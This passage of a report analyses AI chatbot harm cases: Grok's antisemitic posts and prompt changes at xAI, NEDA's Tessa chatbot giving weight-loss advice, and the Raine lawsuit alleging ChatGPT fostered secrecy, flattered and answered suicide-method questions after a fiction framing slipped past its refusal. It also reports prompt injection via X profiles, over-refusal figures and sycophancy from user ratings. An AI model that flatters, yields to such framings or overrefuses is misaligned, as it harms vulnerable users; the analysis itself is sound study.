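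They then searched a million web documents for text that activates these features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make a model malicious, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that another model had written from the same material did. The form of the training examples seems to matter as well as their subject, which weakens the case for blaming the posts on such text and filtering it out.

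None of these teams examined Grok, and a simpler explanation involves no villain. Zhang and colleagues found that language models tend to produce toxic text when given toxic prompts, though less so after fine-tuning. A bot that reads hostile threads and is told to match their tone may be showing the same tendency. Under both explanations, the instructions would be dangerous on X but fairly harmless on a page of recipes.

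### The missing test and the missing filter

xAI said it normally tests a new model together with the bot's prompt, including against the kinds of people who post on X. It did not say whether anyone had run those tests on the July update. Replaying a few hundred hostile threads with the old and new code would probably have exposed the problem, since xAI used simulations of this kind afterwards to confirm the repair. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) describes a way to identify the parts of a prompt that cause toxic output, so that developers can rewrite them before release. xAI's ablations served a similar purpose, but only after the posts were public.

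Developers might also look inside the model for early signs. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature become more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, even though they still found nothing wrong when they tested the model's answers. They tried this on training data, though, and it is an open question whether it would work as a check on new prompts.

Filtering of the bot's output was weak at best. On the evening of 8 July, the Grok account announced that xAI had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which a good filter would already have done. Even a poor filter might have raised the alarm. If a filter catches one abusive post in ten and its errors are independent, the chance that it misses 100 in a row is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. Real errors are correlated, however, because a classifier that misses a phrase once tends to keep missing it, and a phrase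 Grok often repeated, from a meme about Jewish surnames, contains no slur. It would therefore be useful to add an alarm for phrases that the bot suddenly repeats, which is easy to build.

### Who controlled the instructions

xAI had had two warnings that year. In February, users discovered an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone for confirmation. On 14 May someone altered it again, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes. In the statement that VentureBeat printed, xAI said that the May change had circumvented its review process. It promised to publish its prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have a team monitor the bot around the clock.

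These promises did not prevent the July posts. The published prompts lacked the lines that xAI later blamed. Willison called the manual process for publishing them clearly inadequate and recommended an automatic one. Reviewing edits to a prompt will not necessarily catch a change to the code that assembles it. The monitoring did not lead to a quick shutdown either. xAI noticed the posts in the morning but left the bot running until after three in the afternoon.

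The tone was deliberate. Musk wanted a chatbot that was less "woke", and in June he had asked X users for politically incorrect facts to train it on. Many of the replies were false, including one that said Covid vaccines had killed millions. Someone at xAI had also once written the outdated instructions for Grok to follow.

The three incidents call for different measures:

| Measure | February and May changes | July posts |
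|---|---|---|
| Approval of every prompt edit by a second person | Would probably have stopped both | Would have helped only if it covered the surrounding code |
| Automatic publication of the full instructions | Would have exposed both sooner | Would have exposed the outdated lines, if someone was looking |
| Tests on saved threads before release | Would have caught May's change, but perhaps not February's | Would probably have caught the problem |
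| Output filter for hate speech | Little use, as most of the replies were not abusive | Would have blocked the most explicit posts |
| Staff with authority to switch the bot off at once | Would have shortened May's incident | Would have cut the 16 hours |
| A different choice of tone by management | Little effect | Would have removed the main reason for such instructions |

The tests and the filter are ordinary technical measures, and together they would probably have stopped most of the abuse in July. This counts against the strong thesis that technical work is secondary. But it is hard to explain why these measures were missing or inadequate after two warnings without looking at the company. The socio-technical argument predicts this sort of failure between model and organisation.

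### After the shutdown

Grok 4 came out on 9 July, the day after the posts. Within a week xAI had to correct it too, as it explained in a note that Willison quotes. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found the viral posts and answered "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for Musk's, although The Decoder pointed out that nothing in its official prompt told it to. xAI edited the prompt again to ask for answers based on independent analysis rather than the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

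Turkey restricted access to the chatbot over insults to its president. In the United States, a bipartisan group of 14 senators and two House members signed the letter of 21 July. They asked xAI what tests it ran before each update, whether it had followed a different process in May or July, and whether those tests had shown any signs of antisemitism. They wanted answers by 11 August, but such a letter has no legal force.

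The scandal did not stop big customers from using Grok. On the day xAI explained the posts, Tesla, which Musk also runs, announced that it was putting the chatbot in its cars, according to *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown*. A few days later, the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. By June 2026, according to Bode and Masnick of the website Techdirt, the Justice Department was asking a court to dismiss a pollution lawsuit against xAI, partly because the company's work supported military operations.

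A similar failure occurred in August 2026, thirteen months after the Hitler posts. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reported that users put abusive claims about Musk in their X profiles and got Grok to repeat them, and that the bot even called for Musk's assassination. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports that Grok itself attributed the failure to prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a model is only supposed to read. A chatbot's account of its own errors is poor evidence, but this one fits what the users did.

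The most serious legal action so far concerns images. In November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and affiliated companies, alleging that Grok generated sexualised images of children and of non-consenting adults despite promised safety measures (Puri, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States*). New Mexico sued on similar grounds days later and named Musk personally as a defendant. The state alleges that staff warnings about the problem were ignored (MadRobot, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself*).

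## Tessa, the eating disorder chatbot withdrawn in 2023

The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) withdrew Tessa, a chatbot on its website, on 30 May 2023 after the chatbot was criticised for giving polite advice about losing weight. Doctors and magazines often give such advice, whereas Grok's posts about Hitler would have been offensive almost anywhere. But many people visit NEDA's website because they have anorexia, bulimia or another eating disorder, and dieting can make these illnesses worse.

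### A course in eight conversations

Fewer than 20% of people who develop an eating disorder receive treatment, so researchers have tried to prevent the illness with online courses. One of these, Student Bodies, uses techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy to help young women question the idea that they must be thin. It worked better when a human moderator encouraged participants, but paying moderators would have made it too expensive to offer widely. In 2018 NEDA funded a team that included the psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft to look for ways technology could help.

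In *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (2022), Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues describe how they turned the course into a chatbot. Tessa led each user through an introduction and eight conversations, on subjects such as exercise, the media and critical comments. It was rule-based, meaning it picked its replies from a prewritten script. The software came from X2AI, a company later renamed Cass.

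A script keeps a chatbot from making up responses, but its writers cannot anticipate everything people will type. When Tessa asked for a small healthy eating goal, one user answered "Don't eat", and Tessa congratulated them on their hard work. The researchers changed the reply to thank users for thinking about the question, but admitted that it still did not address the problem. Another user wrote that conversations criticising bodies were "only hurting myself", which triggered a crisis module that asked about suicide. The exchange kept repeating itself until the user wrote "I broke the bot" and left.

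The team found these faults by reading transcripts, which contained 52,129 comments from 2,409 users. Seven reviewers shared the work, which took at most 60 hours over six months. By the spring of 2020 they were finding only minor errors. The team still recommended regular reviews after a chatbot was "finalized", because any later change could introduce new faults.

### What the trial found

Fitzsimmons-Craft's team then ran a randomised trial, reported in *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022). They assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to either Tessa or a waiting list, and followed them for six months.

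Concerns about weight and shape fell further in the Tessa group. The average changes in the two groups differed by about a fifth of a standard deviation after three months (effect size *d* = 0.20) and after six (*d* = 0.19), which researchers usually call a small effect. Overall eating disorder symptoms also fell further at three months (*d* = 0.29), but not at six. Tessa made no measurable difference to depression, anxiety or how far the women accepted thinness as an ideal, which was one of the main things the course was meant to change.

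The most encouraging result was that, after six months, the odds of still being below the threshold for an eating disorder were 2.13 times as high in the Tessa group as in the waiting-list group (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59). For example, if 80% of the women on the waiting list were still below the threshold (odds of 4 to 1), just under 90% of Tessa's users would be (odds of about 8.5 to 1).

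That is a good result for a cheap automated course. But a waiting list is easy to outperform, and the trial could not show whether Tessa was better than a person or any other programme. The researchers also excluded women who already appeared to have an eating disorder, and gave them details of other help, including NEDA's helpline.

### From helpline to chatbot

NEDA began offering Tessa to the public in February 2022, and more than 5,000 people used it over the next 15 months, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. WAER's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot* (2023) reports that nearly 70,000 people used NEDA's human helpline in 2022. Five or six paid staff ran the helpline with two supervisors and a rotating group of 90 to 165 volunteers, many of whom had recovered from eating disorders.

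Contacts to the helpline had more than doubled since before the pandemic. More of the people getting in touch were suicidal or described abuse, and some people waited 6 to 11 days for an answer. NEDA's managers said that the volunteers had no crisis training and that legal duties to report abuse and self-harm were driving up insurance costs.

On 27 March 2023, NEDA's helpline staff formally notified the organization that they had voted to form a union. Four days later, its board chair told them that the helpline would wind down, "with a transition to Tessa" expected around 1 June. In Labor Notes' *A Union Busting Chatbot?* (2023), the workers linked the closure to the vote, but NEDA denies the connection. NEDA later said that its decisions about the helpline and Tessa were separate and that people had conflated them, which is hard to reconcile with what its chair had told the staff.

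In an article by Kate Wells of Michigan Radio, republished by WAER, Fitzsimmons-Craft said Tessa taught strategies for dealing with disordered eating and body image. She never presented it as a substitute for the helpline, and said it was not "a listening ear" as the helpline had been.

### The advice and the withdrawal

WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) describes how Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled for years with an eating disorder that began in childhood, tried Tessa after hearing about the closure. She asked how it supported people with eating disorders, and its suggestions included resources for "healthy eating habits". When she asked for details, Tessa gave her a weekly weight-loss target and a daily calorie limit. The advice reminded her of what she had heard at Weight Watchers when she was 10.

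Tessa also warned against losing weight too fast and suggested seeing a professional, according to *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down AI chatbot* (Becker's Behavioral Health). These cautions are sensible for an ordinary dieter but did little to help someone whose illness makes any weight-loss target dangerous.

*NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* (2023) reports that NEDA at first dismissed Maxwell's account in a statement it later deleted. NEDA took Tessa down less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent screenshots.

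### Who changed Tessa, and who knew

Michiel Rauws, the chief executive of Cass, said in The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023) that the company had added an AI component to its chatbots, including Tessa, in 2022. WYSU quotes him as calling this a "systems upgrade" with an "enhanced question and answer feature". The feature used generative AI, so it could compose new answers as well as choose from the script.

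Rauws said the change was part of NEDA's contract. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said nobody had told NEDA about it and NEDA would never have approved it. Fitzsimmons-Craft does not seem to have known either. In the interview WAER published as the scandal broke, she still described Tessa as rule-based and unable to "go off the rails".

The new feature probably produced the advice that Maxwell received, but it may not explain an earlier complaint. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating disorder charity, sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa told her to choose fruit over "unhealthy" snacks such as chips. Rauws says that text was prewritten, and Fitzsimmons-Craft says her team did not write it. If both are right, someone else had edited the script, so the safety of a scripted chatbot also depends on controlling who can edit it.

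Rauws also says that in early 2023 NEDA reported a generated answer that broke its guidelines, and that Cass dealt with it at once. Thompson said she did not know which incident he meant. Even if NEDA did report it, NEDA would not necessarily have known from a bad answer that a new kind of software had written it.

Sharp, Torous and West (2023), in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, argue that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because an AI algorithm judged the tone of users' messages. They cite a reply in which Tessa praised the "great qualities" of someone who had just listed reasons for self-hatred. This seems backwards, because Chan and colleagues present that reply as a failure of the fixed script and list tone detection among the remedies. An algorithm that judges tone can select the wrong prewritten reply, but it cannot write new diet advice.

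### A trial of something else

When NEDA suspended Tessa, Thompson pointed to the trial with 700 women. By then the trial was poor evidence about what visitors to the website were using:

| | The trial | NEDA's website in May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Scripted replies, with some AI to judge tone | Scripts and a feature that generated answers |
| Users | Women at high risk who did not yet have an eating disorder | Anyone, including people who were ill |
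| Use | A fixed course | The course and users' own questions |
| Alternative for users | A waiting list | A staffed helpline that was closing |

The course itself may have worked as well as before for women like those in the trial. But that trial did not test the generated answers or compare Tessa with the helpline. Sharp, Torous and West write more generally that results for a rule-based chatbot may not apply to an AI one, and that results for an AI chatbot may not hold after an upgrade.

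A trial of this size can also miss rare harms in the version it does test. If a chatbot gives seriously harmful advice to one user in 1,000, the chance that none of 350 users receives it is 0.999^350, or about 70%. The trial was designed to test whether Tessa helped on average, and 350 users in each group is enough for that.

Repeating a six-month trial after every update would be impractical. Cass or NEDA could instead have run the thousands of comments in the old transcripts through the new version and had a clinician read a sample of the answers. At the rate of the original reviews, this would have taken a few days' work.

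Later projects with other rule-based chatbots have begun to fill some of the gaps. Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues ran a trial among people awaiting treatment for an eating disorder, the group that Tessa's trial had left out (*The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, 2025). Sharp, Marini and colleagues surveyed users of the chatbot JEM during its first six months in public use (*Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada*, 2026).

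### Ordinary advice for the wrong reader

The case illustrates the premise that harm depends on the reader and the setting. Winecoff and Klyman (2025), in *From Symptoms to Systems*, interviewed 15 experts on eating disorders, including Fitzsimmons-Craft and Maxwell. Fitzsimmons-Craft told them that a chatbot's answer may match official guidelines and still be "just wrong for this population". Another clinician, Brittany Matheson, gave the example of a doughnut for breakfast, which may be a bad idea for someone with diabetes and the healthiest choice for someone with anorexia.

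The experts also explained that even accurate general advice can do harm. People with anorexia may take a figure for a "normal" diet as a rule they must obey, so clinicians avoid debating such figures. If a patient asks why they need so many calories, a clinician might ask what is making them uncertain about eating, while a chatbot tends to answer the question.

The line between ordinary and dangerous advice is less sharp than this suggests. The experts disagreed about whether weight-loss advice does more good than harm for anyone. Maxwell described how such advice lets people who are not thin go undiagnosed, as she did for 19 years. A doctor could have given her this advice thinking she was the ordinary patient it was meant for.

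### Whether a filter would have helped

A toxicity filter would have passed Tessa's advice, which contained nothing rude. A standard self-harm filter might have passed it too. Winecoff and Klyman point out that an early safety benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons had a category for eating disorders but explicitly excluded dieting advice.

Filtering harmful output would have been much easier on NEDA's website than in a general chatbot, because users' likely vulnerabilities were clear from the setting and did not have to be inferred from their messages. An instruction to block calorie targets, weighing and weight-loss plans would probably have caught what Maxwell was told. It would also have blocked some useful material, since people in recovery need to talk about food and weight, but NEDA could have accepted that loss if it had referred those users to a person. The remark about snacks would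 have been harder to catch because it contained no numbers and resembled ordinary healthy-eating advice.

A filter could have used what NEDA, Cass and the researchers knew only if someone had combined it. NEDA knew who visited its website and had a policy against diet advice, but said it did not know that Tessa could now compose answers. Cass knew about the new feature, which it had also added to its other chatbots. The researchers knew from the transcripts how badly a harmless-looking reply could go wrong, but their lead psychologist was still describing the old version of Tessa.

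The failure fits fairly well with the weak thesis that technical measures are insufficient. It is harder to reconcile with the strong thesis, because the original script was a technical measure and was very effective at preventing invented diet advice. Cass could have prevented Maxwell's conversation by leaving the new feature off.

### Current models

*Safer for Whom?* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Fitzsimmons-Craft, gives some idea of how much context helps a general-purpose model. The team put 97 questions from an online eating disorder forum to three open-weight models, GLM-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, asking each question alone and then with 16 short user profiles. Claude graded the answers for seven kinds of harm, on a scale where 100% means low risk in every category.

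High-risk ratings were about twice as common without a profile as with one, although the questions often contained the forum's own slang. A profile that mentioned an eating disorder raised the average score by 10 to 14 points. This context was not enough, as average scores with a profile still ranged from 67.7% for Qwen to 82.8% for GLM. These scores may be too high, since Claude underestimated the risk in 18% of the judgements that a clinician checked and overestimated it in only 7%.

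A model can also overreact to context. In *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) tested three smaller, older models with 11,712 prompts. Gemma 2 flatly refused about 5% of ordinary requests in a neutral context, but 94% when the context suggested a risk, as in "I have anorexia. Can I eat butter?" A clinician on the team rated 268 replies from the three models and judged only 44.7% safe, including every flat refusal. Counting every refusal as safe seems lenient, because someone with anorexia could easily take a refusal to mean that they shouldn't eat the butter.

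Commercial models have similar problems. In mpathic's *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots* (2026), clinicians scored longer conversations with leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both since superseded. All did worse on eating disorders than on suicide risk, and missed subtler signs of danger. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) notes that the leading labs pay mpathic for advice, though this result reflects poorly on their models.

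Fitzsimmons-Craft still thinks that chatbots can help. *From Skepticism to Support* (Jacobson, Lampe and Fitzsimmons-Craft, 2025) defends specialised AI developed by experts and warns that general-purpose AI often produces harmful content about eating disorders.

Wang, Chu and colleagues found the largest gap between users of different body sizes. Answers to the same questions scored higher when the user's profile gave a low body mass index than when it gave a high one, by about 15 points for Gemma and GLM and 25 points for Qwen. Some extra caution is reasonable, because losing weight is more dangerous for someone already underweight. But people with larger bodies can also have a severe restrictive eating disorder, and these models gave them less careful advice, much as Maxwell says happened to her.

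## ChatGPT, the death of Adam Raine and the lawsuits against OpenAI

Anyone who opened NEDA's website was probably worried about an eating disorder. People open ChatGPT for almost anything, so OpenAI can't infer a similar worry from the visit alone. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for help with geometry and chemistry. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025.

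Adam Raine's parents, Matthew and Maria, found his conversations with ChatGPT when they searched his devices. On 26 August 2025 they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI, Complaint* (2025), quotes the conversations at length, but the excerpts are one side's selection. In an earlier case, a Belgian widow told the newspaper La Libre in 2023 that her husband had killed himself after weeks of talking to a chatbot on the app Chai.

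### Seven months of conversations

The Raines say Adam's conversations with ChatGPT moved gradually from homework to hobbies and then, by late autumn, to his feelings. Adam wrote that he felt nothing after his dog and his grandmother died. ChatGPT replied that numbness can be the brain's way of protecting itself, and offered to talk more. The Raines object that ChatGPT kept him talking and never pointed him to anyone else, though many people would find the reply kind.

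In December, Adam wrote that he found it calming to know that suicide was possible. ChatGPT answered that many anxious people find solace in imagining an "escape hatch". In the passage the Raines quote, the chatbot did not ask whether he was in danger.

Raine's parents allege that from January 2025 ChatGPT answered his questions about suicide methods, sometimes adding crisis resources before continuing. They say he attempted suicide four times between 22 March and 4 April and told ChatGPT each time. Some of its replies were sensible. It told him that the part of him that hesitated was worth listening to, and after an overdose it warned him that he could be in danger even if he felt fine.

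The allegations about secrecy are more specific. After Adam described a difficult talk with his mother, ChatGPT allegedly called it "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain. Minutes later, he wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to leave it there and offered to help him work out whom he could safely talk to, or to "keep it just here, just us".

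The Raines allege that in Adam's last days ChatGPT praised his plan, offered to help him write a note to his parents, and answered a technical question about his preparations a few hours before he died. Their account therefore includes all four ways a reply can harm someone at risk, from giving means to failing to respond. They also say ChatGPT advised him to get help, often in the same conversations.

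### The flagged messages

The Raines also give figures for what OpenAI's own safety classifier detected:

- It flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%.
- The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.
- The photograph he sent on his last night, which showed his preparations, scored 0% for self-harm risk.

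They add that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times. That comparison proves little by itself, because a reply urging someone to call a suicide prevention line also mentions suicide.

The Raines' lawyers make these claims on "information and belief", meaning that they believe them but do not know them first-hand. They do not explain how they obtained the scores. The complaint names OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier that outside developers can use, so the lawyers may have run the chat history through it afterwards. If so, the scores would show what the classifier could detect, but not what anyone at OpenAI knew.

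If the counts are right, the trend is more informative than any single score. A message that scores 60% might be about a song or a novel, but a rise to more than 20 flags a week, in an account whose stored memory gave the user's age as 16, is much harder to explain innocently. Part of the rise probably came from heavier use, since Adam and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day. The 0% score suggests that the classifier scored the photograph without the months of conversation around it.

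### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company called the death a tragedy but argued that a full reading of the chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause it. Its lawyers wrote that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about having had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he first used it. According to Insurance Journal (2025), he also told the chatbot in his last weeks that he had repeatedly asked people for help and been ignored.

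OpenAI also argued that Adam had broken its terms of use and deliberately worked around its safety filters, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports. In its filing, the company blamed the harm partly on his "failure to heed warnings" and on other people's failure to respond to his distress, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

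The two sides agree on more of the facts than their tone suggests. The Raines themselves quote ChatGPT offering crisis resources and Adam writing that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. The dispute is mostly about what happened after ChatGPT offered those resources. In one exchange, ChatGPT resisted a question and gave crisis resources, but answered after Adam said he was asking for a fictional character.

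OpenAI treats this as getting around a safeguard. The Raines say ChatGPT had just offered to help if Adam was asking for a piece of writing, giving him the excuse. If that is how the exchange went, the safeguard was weak, regardless of what the terms of use forbade.

OpenAI's figure of 100 referrals is also hard to interpret. It would amount to roughly one referral for every four of the 377 flagged messages, but it does not show whether the rest of each reply supported the referral or undercut it.

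According to OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the complaint used selected parts of the chats that need more context. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public could not read them. By 17 December the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed, so outsiders may eventually be able to check which side quoted more fairly.

### Sycophancy and users' ratings

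The Raines argue that OpenAI's design of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, led to the harmful replies. Part of their case concerns sycophancy, which users' ratings can encourage just as paid raters' preferences can. ChatGPT users can give any reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down, but they rate what they have just read, so their ratings can't reflect what a reply led to a month later.

The effect depends on how much weight the ratings get. Suppose the main reward scores an honest reply 0.5 higher than an agreeable one, while the ratings score the agreeable reply 1 higher. If the ratings make up a share *w* of the total reward, the agreeable reply's advantage is

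*w* − 0.5(1 − *w*)

This is negative until *w* reaches one third. Under the RLHF formula given earlier, with β = 0.1 and equal starting odds, the tuned model gives the agreeable reply 12% of the time when *w* is 0.2, 38% at 0.3 and 73% at 0.4. The numbers are invented, but they show how a modest change in weighting can turn a mostly honest model into a mostly agreeable one.

Something like this happened to GPT-4o. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and bad decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. In a post on 2 May it explained that it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update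 because automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had given good results.

The Raines quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was describing the April update, which came out two weeks after Adam died, so the update cannot explain anything he read. Earlier versions may well have been sycophantic too, but the Raines will need separate evidence of that.

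### Safeguards in long conversations

A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, or as much of it as fits in the model's context window. After hundreds of intimate and accepting messages, the most likely next reply is another in the same tone. Safety training that relied mostly on short exchanges may do little to change this.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post called "Helping people when they need it most", which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) mentions. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but many messages later give an answer that broke its rules.

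The Raines cite test results from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5. On requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100% with single prompts but 73.5% in conversations with several turns. The longer conversations may not explain the whole drop, because the newer tests probably also had harder questions. Even so, tests with single prompts could not have revealed a failure that develops over months.

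### Memory and warmth

ChatGPT's memory feature, which OpenAI switched on by default, saves details from one conversation and uses them in later ones. The Raines allege that it stored Adam's age, his beliefs and his statement that ChatGPT was his "primary lifeline", and that the model used such details to sound like someone who knew him. ChatGPT was also available at any hour and used phrases such as "I'm here for you". The Raines say it told Adam in one reply that his brother knew only the side Adam let him see, whereas ChatGPT had seen everything.

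The same memory could have protected Adam. Kempermann and colleagues found that giving a model a few facts about a vulnerable user made its answers somewhat safer, and ChatGPT had far more information than that about Adam. But such context helps only if someone has also decided how the model should use it. The Raines allege that OpenAI's rules required the model to "assume best intentions" and barred it from asking users what they intended. If they are right, OpenAI used what it had stored to personalise the replies but not to judge the danger.

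### A classifier that set nothing in motion

A safety classifier protects people only if its scores lead to action. The Raines allege that the scores never led OpenAI to end a conversation, alert Adam's parents or bring in a person, even though it automatically blocked requests for copyrighted text. The comparison is not entirely fair, because refusing to reproduce a book does the user little harm, whereas cutting off a suicidal teenager could leave him alone at the worst moment.

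The Raines nevertheless want the court to order OpenAI to end conversations automatically when users discuss self-harm or suicide methods. This conflicts with OpenAI's current Model Spec, under which the model should not withdraw from a user who mentions suicidal thoughts. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* cites clinical research in which talking about such thoughts helped patients, and suggests that crisis responders could read flagged conversations and step in. That would end the chatbot's involvement without abandoning the user, but it would need a great many trained people.

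The family's other demands include age verification, parental controls, reports to parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts, warnings about dependency, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. Only some of these are technical measures. After the suit, OpenAI announced several changes, including parental controls.

OpenAI has conceded some of the alleged mechanisms, in general terms:

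| Alleged mechanism | What OpenAI has acknowledged |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | It made GPT-4o too agreeable with the update of 25 April 2025, partly through users' ratings |
| Safeguards that weaken in long conversations | Its safety training can degrade as a conversation grows |
| Memory and human-like warmth | Memory can sometimes make sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect |
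| Classifier scores that led to no action | Its classifiers sometimes rated dangerous content too low to block it |

It denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death.

### Nineteen other users

Most of what the public knows about these mechanisms comes from the two parties. The delusional spirals study provides evidence from the chat logs of 19 other people who said, or whose families said, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o. A language model labelled the messages using 28 categories, and two researchers checked every message it labelled as suicidal.

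By the study's definition, more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. The definition is broad, because it includes summarising what the user has just said, which counsellors do on purpose. The chatbots gave the user or the user's ideas grand significance in 37.5% of their messages, which is a narrower and more worrying category.

The 19 people, one of whom died by suicide, wrote 69 messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm. In 9.9% of these cases, the chatbot then encouraged or facilitated self-harm. With so few messages, the true rate for such users could plausibly be from about 5% to 19%, and the actual range is wider because several messages may come from one person.

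The study also found that conversations went on more than twice as long after a message in which either side expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages. The researchers claim only a correlation. Affection may have kept people talking, or people who were going to talk for hours anyway may have become attached.

The researchers did not rely on the Raines' evidence, but they have ties to both sides of the wider litigation. OpenAI gave them a gift and free use of its models, and they thank Allan Brooks, who is suing OpenAI, for connecting them with participants. A bigger limitation is that they chose only logs that showed signs of delusion and had no ordinary users for comparison. Their results make it more believable that GPT-4o behaved as the Raines describe, but cannot show how often it did so.

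### Why a chat log cannot settle causation

The number of suicides among ChatGPT users is poor evidence of whether ChatGPT causes or prevents suicide. In February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The world's suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, roughly 80,000 of those users would die by suicide every year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. A chatbot could also contribute to some deaths while preventing more.

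The transcripts are more informative than the number of deaths, but they cannot show what Adam would have done without ChatGPT. His messages became darker over the months. ChatGPT's replies may have deepened his despair, or he may have written to it more because he was getting worse, or both. The transcripts also include only what he chose to type, and he may have told other people things he didn't tell ChatGPT.

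Causation is also harder to prove for some allegations than for others. OpenAI says that Adam found information about suicide elsewhere, including on another AI platform. If so, ChatGPT's answers to his questions about methods may have made less difference. The effect of encouragement is even harder to isolate, because it would have built up over thousands of messages.

The secrecy allegation is the clearest example of how events might have gone differently. Adam allegedly proposed a specific act that might have brought help, and ChatGPT discouraged it. But nobody can know whether he would have acted on the proposal or whether his family would have understood in time.

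The legal standard for proving causation is lower than the scientific one. Under California law, the Raines must show that OpenAI's conduct was a "substantial factor" in Adam's death, which means more than a trivial contribution. It does not have to be the only cause, so Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts do not defeat the claim, though they give OpenAI another explanation to put to a jury.

Better evidence would have to come from many users. If OpenAI gave a new model to some people earlier than others, researchers could compare how often each group wrote about suicide attempts or sought help. OpenAI holds most of the data needed for this comparison. The researchers who studied delusional spirals want companies to share anonymised reports of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers and public health authorities.

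### Thirty-three cases in San Francisco

The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits against OpenAI in November 2025. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), issued by Judge Stephen Murphy on 3 February 2026, joined twelve cases from around California into one proceeding, JCCP 5431, so that a single judge could manage them. OpenAI supported coordination. The Raines opposed it, and the order paused their case and the others until the proceeding had a trial judge.

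By 1 December 2026 the proceeding had grown to 33 suits under Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of the eight cases in the original request concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Others come from living users, such as Brooks, who allege psychological harm.

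One of the newer plaintiffs is Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026. Habib alleges that ChatGPT steered conversations about Stoic philosophy towards dark ideas, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when Mathias asked whether he should kill himself. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, he describes how often the chatbot returned to the same few philosophical terms. OpenAI had introduced parental controls seven months before Mathias died, so this suit concerns a later version of ChatGPT than the one Adam used.

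### Defective product or faulty service?

The families rely mainly on product liability, the law governing harm caused by defective products. California courts can find a design defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. The Raines argue that GPT-4o fails both tests, and point to OpenAI's blocks on copyrighted material as proof that a safer design was possible. They also claim that OpenAI failed to warn parents about dangers it knew or could have known about.

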